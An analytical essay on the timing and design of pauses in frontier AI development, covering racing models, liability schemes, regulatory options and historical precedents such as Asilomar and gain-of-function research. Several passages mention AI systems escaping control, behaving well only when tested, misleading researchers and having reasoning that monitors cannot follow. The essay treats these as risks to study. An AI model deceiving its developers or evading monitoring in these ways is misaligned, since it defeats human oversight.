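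His test uses a small rise in productivity compared with Bostrom's burst. The invented burst above made safety progress about twenty times as fast. With an increase that large, starting the pause later lowers the risk more than pausing immediately, even if no knowledge fades. But the best time to start is only about month 6, and waiting until then lowers the risk by only three more points.

So even a very large increase in productivity is not enough to favour a pause at the end of the period. The two models differ more about when the danger arises. Gan's laboratory has already taken nearly all of its risk by the time Bostrom's pause begins. Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system is complete. An early pause is better if systems are likely to escape during development, but it may use up valuable time on the wrong system if most of the danger comes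 from deploying the finished one.

In Gan's scenario, pausing too early is usually less harmful than pausing too late. Starting at once when month 9 would have been better adds three points of risk, while starting in month 9 when it would have been better to start at once adds about eight. This comparison leaves out a political cost that Bostrom mentions. People may decide that a premature pause was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. The early pause in the scenario starts when AI has fully automated software engineering, so the result does not show that a pause should have begun years before that.

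### What the 15 per cent depends on

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates. The fall from 75 to 15 per cent is especially weak evidence that an early pause would work, because he assumed that it would when he set the productivity of safety research. He took the AI Futures Project's illustrative drop from 75 to 40 per cent, treated it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start with the usual level of safety research, and calculated how productive that research would have to be to produce the drop. The project had attributed the drop to a cap on risk, which might slow development at quite different times.

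If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and the hazards at full speed stay the same, the 12-month pause leaves a risk of about 38 per cent. The risk is about 56 per cent if the research is a quarter as productive as he assumes, and slightly more than 75 per cent if it achieves nothing.

Even the weaker results could justify a year's delay for people alive today. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the pause cuts the risk of losing control of AI by 19 percentage points. If losing control killed everyone only one time in ten, the risk of everyone dying would still fall by nearly two points. That is more than twice the 0.8-point reduction needed for a year's delay to save more lives than it loses. The benefit would be much smaller for someone who puts the risk of losing control at full speed at 5 per cent instead of 75.

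### Learn, then replay

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the danger low without delaying development beyond a set limit. In his scenario, the regulator caps the total hazard at 4.9 per cent a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need roughly that long to catch up.

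His proposed method, "learn-then-replay", relies on the growth of compute. For the first year, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its systems. Compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule exactly a year late, using 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 and putting the rest into safety.

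Whether this keeps both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk would be 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes just under three months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed value (17.2/30), no plan can keep both promises.

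Learn-then-replay needs productivity to be at least 0.69 times the assumed value, because the laboratory must also spend compute building the stronger systems, and each advance carries step risk. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether some other plan would work. Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole period at 0.69, and 2 per cent at the full assumed productivity. But if half of the early knowledge fades, the plan needs 1.07 times the assumed productivity, so it would break one of the promises even if productivity were as high as assumed.

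Under the plan, customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get over five years. A private company might not survive that long without revenue. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, it could allow a version with seven and a half months of learning, after which 39 per cent of compute would go to customers. Customers would then lose about 4 per cent of five years' value, and an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe would remain.

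A monthly cap without a deadline also performs badly when productivity is low. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, with the risk at full speed still 75 per cent, the cap delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 points. The laboratory stays under the limit each month but spends years running dangerous systems. In the same case, minimum compute shares lower the risk by 15 points and delay development by only a year. The AI Futures Project's preferred option could therefore be worse than its simpler one if safety research is unproductive. A limit on total risk, which Gan mentions as an alternative, would not reward a company for spreading the same danger over more months.

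### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. A regulator therefore can't tell whether such research is more than 69% as productive as Gan assumes, even if Amodei is right that current systems are a gold mine for it.

The best available evidence concerns specific kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems act as alignment researchers, proposing training methods and data to correct ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a system to ignore its restrictions). Public benchmarks already measure such failures, so the automated researchers could test whether a method worked. They had to improve a model's scores on several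 safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

Across the ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour. The improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to audits of longer conversations. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced people.

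This is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work on problems that people already know how to measure. We can't convert it into Gan's productivity figure, because halving a system's deception score on a benchmark might lower the chance of losing control by much more or much less than half. Benchmarks may also miss the dangerous failures, such as a system that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

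The result suggests that Gan may be too pessimistic about diminishing returns. He assumes that twenty times as much safety compute produces less than three times as much learning. If a laboratory can use extra compute to run more automated researchers, instead of waiting for scarce human experts, returns may diminish more slowly. In a version of his scenario where safety research benefits from growing compute, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety lowers catastrophe risk by 13 points more.

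The implications of automated research for when to pause are less clear. If stronger systems are much better researchers, that favours waiting for them before pausing, as Bostrom and the AI Futures Project suggest. But the experiment also showed that existing systems can do useful work, which makes an early pause more attractive. Comparing successive generations of AI on the same safety problems would help show how quickly their research improves, but it would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to relying on AI for the hardest problems.

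### How long does safety knowledge last?

The methods that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on systems up to 4.7 times as large as the one the automated researchers had worked with. This supports Gan's assumption that knowledge from one system can protect the next. But his main scenario depends on a much stronger assumption, that lessons from an AI that has just automated software engineering keep their full value for one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Even if a system several times larger fails in familiar ways, a much more capable one may have new reasons and means to deceive its developers.

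There is some evidence that knowledge also fades. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, that this system's reasoning is harder to monitor. Developers can look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a system writes out before it acts. If they can follow less of a stronger system's reasoning, some of what they learned about monitoring weaker ones loses its value. This evidence covers one system and one kind of safeguard, so we cannot infer from it whether 10 or 50 per cent of all safety knowledge would fade over Gan's 18 months.

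MIRI would expect a much greater loss, since it does not expect experience with weak systems to carry over well to dangerous ones. That is a reason to doubt Gan's early pause, but also a reason not to rely on a short pause at the end, because the system researchers most needed to study might mislead them. On this view, neither pause gives much protection unless researchers learn to predict how a system will act once it has a real chance of taking power.

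Developers could measure part of the fading directly by applying the previous system's safety methods, unchanged, to each stronger system they train and recording how much of the benefit remains. If most of it remained over several generations, a regulator would have more reason to use the available time early. If most of it disappeared, saving some of that time for later systems would be better, provided that people could study them without losing control.

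## Rivals, imperfect control and pauses that do not end

A regulator can save a pause for the most useful moment only if nobody else launches first. In most of the calculations so far, one decision-maker makes the choice and loses only time by waiting. If she has a rival, waiting may also let the rival launch first.

### Two developers who would both rather wait

Suppose two developers face the choice in the launch example. They use the same methods, so either both systems are safe or both are catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe is again 20 per cent. If the systems are safe, the first to launch gets 100 and the other gets 30. If they launch together, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects 65. In a catastrophe, each loses 200, whoever causes it. If both wait for one period, each loses 10, and they learn whether the systems are safe and launch together if they are.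 The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| | Her rival waits | Her rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 42 | −16 |
| She launches now | 40 | 12 |

If she were sure her rival would wait, she would wait too. But compared with launching, waiting gains her only 2 if he also waits and loses her 28 if he launches, so she should launch if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 15 chance that he will. He can make the same calculation about her. Two developers who both want a delay may therefore both launch, and get 12 each instead of 42.

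Competition also raises the standard a test must meet to be worth waiting for. A lone decision-maker should wait for a test that catches only half of the bad cases. With two developers, waiting together for that test is worth 22 to each, which is better than launching together but worse than launching alone. Each would therefore launch even if certain that the other would wait. The same is true with a perfect test if the runner-up gets 20 instead of 30.

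Some developers describe their position similarly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange as evidence that each company would slow down only if its rivals did.

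### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In his model, two players race to deploy AGI, which is worth V to the winner and costs I to deploy. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The follower suffers the catastrophe as well, so the term for it is the same in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to lead as soon as V exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

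If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200, each player will launch once the prize exceeds 12.5, but can expect to gain only if it exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it launch even though they expect to lose. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, players still launch once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the top of the region rises to 262.5, so the greater danger makes more launches harmful without delaying them.

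Tan therefore expects little from warning shots, meaning disasters bad enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. A warning shot may persuade both players that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on when they launch. He thinks such a disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

One change Tan proposes is to make the launcher liable for an unsafe system. The follower would not owe this money, so the liability would not cancel out when a player compares launching with following. Tan finds that a liability of 2D delays the launch until it breaks even for the two players together, since each would lose D. In the example, a liability of 400 raises the launch point from 12.5 to 112.5. The launcher still expects to lose 40 at that point, counting the liability, but it would lose as much if its rival launched. The liability therefore prevents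 launches that are an expected loss for the pair, though a player may still launch at an expected loss to itself.

Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. His formula charges the liability only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in five, so a forfeit on every uncertified launch would need to be only 80. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule suits severe but survivable disasters better. He would combine it with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, promising the runner-up 44 per cent would also raise the launch point to 112.5.

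Even the full liability would restore only part of the value of waiting. It ensures that a launch breaks even, but McDonald and Siegel's model requires a margin above break-even before an irreversible act. Tan's planner also counts only the two players' losses. If the players are companies, the calculation omits most of the people a catastrophe would kill.

### Does it matter who launches?

Tan lists as a limitation that D is the same for both players, but the cancellation does not depend on this. If one country would lose 1,000 and the other 200, each country's own loss still appears on both sides of its comparison. The cancellation depends instead on each player expecting the same loss whether it or its rival launches.

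That may be false, because one developer may be more careful than the other. Tan considers a player who thinks her own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and her rival's has a 75 per cent chance. With D at 200, she should launch first even if the prize is worth nothing, because her launch prevents a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a warning shot could speed up the race if each player thought the other more reckless, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

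The premium can also work in the other direction. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival who is further from launching will launch a safer system. Suppose his system would by then have an 85 per cent chance of being safe, against 80 per cent for hers today. By Tan's formula, she should wait until the prize reaches 25 instead of 12.5, or 75 if the catastrophe is five times as bad. A worse catastrophe now gives her more reason to wait, even though she is certain to lose the race by waiting.

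More importantly, the rival might not launch. In the two-developer game, the catastrophe cancels out of her comparison only if she assumes he will launch. If he waits, her own launch creates the danger. With a catastrophe of −200, she should launch if she thinks he is more than 7 per cent likely to launch, but with a catastrophe of −1,000 that threshold rises to 85 per cent. Tan mentions a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. But a developer that is already racing may still decide not to launch.

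A warning shot could therefore slow a race by making each side expect more restraint from the other. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test of this. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called for pacing after the attack, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. A company can easily voice support without slowing down, so this is weak evidence of restraint, but it counts against the claim that warning shots leave expectations unchanged.

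### When rivals restrain each other

A developer can try to win a race by skimping on safety as well as by launching early. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines this problem. Suppose each of two developers can choose a careful method with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe or a hasty one with a 20 per cent risk. A hasty developer always beats a careful one. The winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both lose 200. If both are careful, each has an expected payoff of 37.5. Either could raise its own to 40 by switching to the hasty method, but if both switch, each has an expected payoff of zero.

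In that model, developers choose once and cannot react to each other. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues adds market structure but keeps the single choice. Fudenberg and Koh's own models let firms watch each other and respond.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where the growth in profit from continuing after its rival has stopped no longer exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

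Perfect information and trust prevent an endless race, but profit-seeking firms may still stop much later than society would want. In one example, pressing on raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80 per cent a year, while the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20 per cent a year and keeps climbing. The firms stop after about three and a half years, when the total chance of disaster has reached 78 per cent. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after 1.9 years, at a total of 44 per cent. Both totals are new calculations from the model's formulas.

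Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms in a race learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. Faster detection usually helps, but it can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that would have stopped first may prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop.

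*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of what safety research can handle, so firms run no risk if they advance in step with safety, or "pace". In an invented example, full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 30 per cent, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities could. By the paper's formulas, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing if getting ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster below 5 per cent a year. Between 5 and 20 per cent, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 20 per cent, they can sustain pacing but not an all-out race.

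Greater danger therefore favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's result. A firm whose rival is pacing is safe as long as it paces too, and it would lose that safety by pulling ahead. Low risks are the worrying ones, because a risk of 4 per cent a year is too small to make these firms slow down but adds up to a 55 per cent chance of disaster over 20 years of racing. Faster safety research would help. If safety advanced 80 per cent as fast as capabilities could, pacing would become possible at a risk of 2 per cent a year.

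Pacing also works best if it begins early. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader whose capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety may pause and let its rival catch up, but one whose safety is far behind keeps racing because it would have to wait too long. The rival may also be a problem, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural study of a two-player race, links unsafe choices to being behind.

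Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the example, if firms discount the future at 15 per cent a year and the risk is 6 per cent, pacing survives only if each firm's internal systems stay hidden for less than about eight months. At a risk of 10 per cent, pacing can survive even if systems stay hidden for more than three years, and at 20 per cent or more it can survive however long they stay hidden.

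Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to launching, but to speed it up near the end, because a country that sees its rival about to win may launch an unsafe system first. Inspections can show whether the other side is keeping an agreement or about to break out of it. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

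### Three ways to delay

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. The simplest is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety. This needs no new law or enforcement, and it ends when a competitor catches up. The developer's staff can study the system they are about to launch, which is where Bostrom expects the fastest learning. But he finds it unclear who is currently ahead, and estimates any lead at a few months. If safety improved as quickly as in the hypothetical burst from the multiphase example, a three-month lead would cut a launch risk of 20 per cent to 11 per cent. The pause could last longer if the leader found something alarming enough to persuade the competitor to stop too.

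A national moratorium binds every developer in a country, so none falls behind the others. It can last until foreign rivals catch up or the government loses interest. If that took 12 months, as in Gan's scenario, the same burst would cut the risk to 6.7 per cent, provided the moratorium let researchers keep working on the finished system, which a blanket ban might not. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely than a leader's own pause to last longer than it should. A moratorium might also exempt national security, which could move the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. A government could instead allow launches that meet a safety standard, but he doubts that it could define the standard precisely enough.

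Badly placed rules can even make systems less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, for a total of 1. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.9, the developer can add nothing and leave all of it to the specialist, so safety falls to 0.9. If the law instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and both companies earn more than without regulation. The model concerns safety standards, not pauses, but it suggests that a government should not restrain only the companies closest to the customer.

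An international agreement can last longest because, if it works, there is no rival to catch up. In the example, waiting six and a quarter years would cut the risk to 3.3 per cent. Most of that reduction comes in the first 15 months, so the extra years matter mainly to people who give great weight to humanity's survival. The agreement might fail because states cheat in secret or accuse each other of cheating, or because the least cooperative states never join. Tight enforcement would reduce those dangers, but Bostrom fears it could make the ban permanent and eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism.

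He also describes a more limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems became feasible, neither could pause alone for long. The two governments might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI data centres were idle. This would avoid much of the apparatus that a permanent ban would need. But the inspectors could not tell whether researchers elsewhere were improving algorithms, and the suspension might end before anyone had solved the problem that prompted it.

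### What builds up while development stops

If a pause stops large training runs but not progress in chips and algorithms, developers can advance very quickly when it ends. Bostrom calls this an overhang and thinks the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

A long pause might become impossible to enforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system costs $10 billion to build today and that the cost falls by three-quarters every year. After ten years, it would cost less than $10,000. If the pause also slowed work on chips and algorithms, so that the cost only halved each year, it would still fall to about $10 million, which a criminal organisation could afford but most individuals could not.

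One reply is that the extra computing power is dangerous only if developers are allowed to use it all at once. In Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan, developers keep to their original pace after the pause and put the extra power into safety. Such a speed limit would deal with much of the overhang. But it would require governments to keep control when everyone expected them to give it up.

Another reply is to restrict chips and algorithm research too, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. This would shrink the overhang but make the pause far more intrusive, because research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. Little overhang would build up during a pause of a few months, so it is mainly an objection to pauses that last many years and restrict only training.

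### Leaving the field to the less careful

A pause may also let a less careful rival launch first. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a risk of 10 per cent, or after a year's pause at 5 per cent. If the rival launches during that year, the risk is 30 per cent. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of the rival launching first is below 20 per cent.

This is a serious objection to pausing alone, especially for a leader with only a few months' advantage. It is weaker when the rival is years behind, or depends on copying the leader's work and would therefore be slowed by the pause too. It is also a convenient argument, and Tan notes that the heads of several leading laboratories have justified their speed by claiming to be safer than their competitors. If two developers each believe they are the more careful one, both will refuse to pause, even though at least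 one of them is wrong.

### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

Officials might extend a pause indefinitely without ever deciding to. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to swim but dreads the cold water, and keeps putting off getting in for one more minute. Suppose an official gives everything after this year half the weight of what happens this year. Launching brings disruption and blame worth −10 at once and benefits worth 15 later, and each year's delay loses 2. To her, launching today is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, while launching next year is worth half of 15 − 10 − 2, which is 1.5. She sincerely plans to launch next year, but when next year comes, the same calculation leads her to delay again. If she weighted both periods equally, launching today would be worth 5 and launching next year only 3.

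A pause can also drag on even when nobody is inconsistent. The people in charge may always belong to a group that can wait, such as healthy people in middle age. By the time they are old enough to want a launch, younger people with their own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The unified control that would stop a race therefore also makes it easier for a pause to become permanent. A law that expires unless officials renew it helps only if they would hesitate to renew it, and the official in the example would renew it every year. She would do better to commit, while the launch is still distant enough for her to judge it fairly, to ending the pause when systems pass a specified test. The test would have to be hard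 to game, because developers would have a strong incentive to train their systems to pass it.

A permanent pause would be a disaster for people who expect AI to cure them, but MIRI would presumably prefer it to launching AI with present methods. How much the risk of a pause becoming permanent matters therefore depends on how likely it is that a safe launch will become possible.

### Using up the chance to pause

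A premature pause may leave people unwilling to pause again. Suppose an early pause would cut launch risk by two percentage points and a late one by ten. The early pause is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the late one by less than 20 percentage points. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause may make a later one less likely, because if nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave them lose credibility, whether or not they were right about the risk.

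An early pause could also make a later one easier. Governments would learn how to monitor data centres, companies would learn whether their rivals keep their word, and customers would find out how much they lose. If this raised the chance of a late pause from 30 to 50 per cent, it would cut the risk by another two percentage points, as much as the early pause itself. Whether an early pause makes later ones easier or harder overall depends on what people see happen. A short pause with a stated purpose and published results should do less damage to the chances of later ones than an open-ended pause with no visible results.

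### Building the capacity to pause

Governments could prepare to stop AI development without stopping it yet. Winter and Bullock make a related proposal in *Radical Optionality*, though they argue for a general capacity to regulate, not specifically a capacity to pause. They think transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, but that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may no longer be able to act.

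They recommend reporting requirements for frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing between allied governments, legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, testing before deployment, and security standards to prevent theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained system). They say these measures would place a negligible burden on companies, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. A negligible burden is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less so for mandatory testing, which could delay a release.

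The proposal applies option value to governments. Suppose the capacity to pause costs 1 to build, and there is a one in four chance that later evidence will justify a pause worth 30. The capacity is worth 7.5, several times its cost. If the government would use it only half of the times it should, the value falls to 3.75. If there is also a one in ten chance that the government imposes a needless pause costing 10, the value falls to 2.75. That still exceeds the cost, but someone who expects governments to use such powers badly could reasonably oppose building it.

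The recommended measures would give governments much better information but little power to stop anything. A regulator who learned from a whistleblower that a training run was dangerous would still need legal authority to halt it and a way to check that it had halted. MIRI's "off switch", which includes tracking hardware and monitoring sites, would provide both, but it would impose much more than a negligible burden.

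Winter and Bullock also want governments to hold off on heavy regulation until the need is clear. Like Rinehart's advice to wait, this works only if danger becomes visible while there is still time to respond. Winter and Bullock's warning about waiting for unmistakable evidence therefore applies to using the capacity as well as building it.

Better information may be valuable even if no government ever orders a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that face a moderate risk can sustain pacing only if they find out soon enough when a rival breaks away. Reporting requirements could help them find out sooner if regulators shared enough of what they learned with the other firms. For example, if each firm could hide its progress for a year, but pacing could survive a detection delay of only eight months, halving the delay to six months would make voluntary restraint possible. Protecting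 model weights would also help, because a leader can use its lead to work on safety only if nobody steals its system in the meantime.

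## What past pauses taught

Scientists, governments and AI companies have all paused risky work to learn more about it. How much they learned, and whether they acted on it, is the closest thing we have to evidence about how a pause on transformative AI would go.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply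 in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They still had almost no evidence about how dangerous the experiments were, but they had worked out how to do them more safely. They would match laboratory precautions to each experiment's estimated danger and use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside. They recommended resuming most of the work on those terms and keeping a few of the most dangerous experiments on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976.

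The moratorium taught biologists how to proceed, but they learned that they had been too worried only by doing the experiments later. NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Partly because of results like this, the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

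The precautions did slow some research. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British government laboratory at Porton Down to work on the human insulin gene, because it had no suitable laboratory at home, and the trip failed. Genentech built the gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently, and produced human insulin that year. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so probably few people died because of the delay. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it, but by then he knew how the experiments had turned out, which nobody knew in 1974.

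Asilomar shows that a pause can work when the people who would have to stop are few, know each other and are mostly funded by public grants. Paul Berg, who helped organize the conference, wrote in 2008 that such agreement would be much harder to reach in a field dominated by corporate scientists, as frontier AI is. The biologists could also test a worrying case on mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody can run a similar test for a superintelligence that tries to escape, because no small, safe version of one exists.

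### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Experiments that give a virus new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, and critics feared that an altered virus would escape. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

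Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, an accident that spread to other people would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

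The pause did not settle the disagreement. The NIH commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The firm could compare altered viruses with natural ones, but it had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate how likely an outbreak was. In 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research raised serious concern and needed closer review. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Kawaoka and Fouchier later received approval to resume.

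After three years, the government had a better way of deciding but knew little more about the risk. The pause stopped experiments without producing the accident data that would have narrowed the gap between the estimates. It affected only about 20 projects at first, and the NIH soon let roughly half of them continue, including work to breed mice that could catch MERS for testing treatments. Nobody has produced a credible count of lives lost or saved. In May 2025 the White House again halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which suggests that the first pause had persuaded few people on either side.

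This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because a pandemic is closer to the catastrophe people fear from AI than anything in Berg's experiments was, and the three-year wait left the central probability about as uncertain as before. If a pause on AI is meant to reveal how large the risk of launching is, someone has to plan the measurements before the pause begins.

### How much evidence to demand from a drug

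The most careful measurements of the harm done by waiting come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects a trial to give an ineffective drug no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. A stricter threshold lets through fewer ineffective drugs, but it also rejects more effective ones unless the trial is larger. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used US data on the burden of disease to calculate which threshold does the least harm to patients.

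The best limit on a useless drug's chance of passing its trial depends on how deadly the disease is. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and has no good treatment, the analysis found a best limit of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual one is too lax.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose half of the drugs that reach a trial work, and the trial is large enough to detect 90 per cent of them at the usual threshold. Let C₁ be the harm from approving a useless drug and C₂ the harm from rejecting a good one. The trial produces a score that averages 0 for useless drugs and 3.24 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator does the least harm by approving drugs that score above

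1.62 + ln(C₁/C₂)/3.24.

| Harm from approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting a good one | Useless drugs that pass | Good drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 1% | 18% |
| Three times as bad | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| A tenth as bad | 18% | 1% |

With these assumptions, the usual threshold is right only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. For a patient who will otherwise die within months, the reverse is much more plausible.

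A looser threshold also shortens the wait. A trial that lets 27.8 per cent of useless drugs through needs a third as many patients as usual to detect the same share of good ones, so it could finish recruiting in about a third of the time. A trial with a threshold of 1.2 per cent would need about a fifth more patients than usual.

This supports Bostrom's claim that someone close to death should accept more risk than someone healthy. But it supports an early launch less than it seems to, because a bad cancer drug harms people who already have cancer, while a bad launch would also kill people with decades ahead of them. For most people, transformative AI is more like a vaccine, and regulators demand very large vaccine trials because the recipients are healthy.

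Regulators who delay a drug can also learn from its use in other countries. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until its American distributor supplied better evidence of its safety. While she waited, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed some 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where only patients in loosely run trials had taken it. Kelsey's delay worked because other countries had not delayed. If every country paused AI, none could learn from another's experience. A country that paused alone could learn from a launch abroad, but not if that launch ended in human extinction.

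### The six months nobody took

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that they use the time to develop shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. No major laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that July.

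The letter, as quoted by Koh and Sanguanmoo, said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The two economists found the call premature in hindsight, because people had learned so much from scaling and it had done so little harm. But they did not rule out restraint in every case, and they acknowledged that governments might fail to act even when action was warranted.

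Six months after the letter appeared, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had achieved more than he expected, citing the US Senate's hearings on AI and the safety summit that Britain was about to hold. This is a reasonable defence of the letter as a warning, but it does not show that a pause would have been useful.

A better defence of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause is that a good outcome does not prove that a gamble was wise. Someone who thought the next systems had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster would still have expected them to cause none. The pause would also have delayed the lessons of scaling by only six months. Amodei's objection that there was little to do with the time does count against the letter. The laboratories could have written protocols, but they had no capable agents to test them on.

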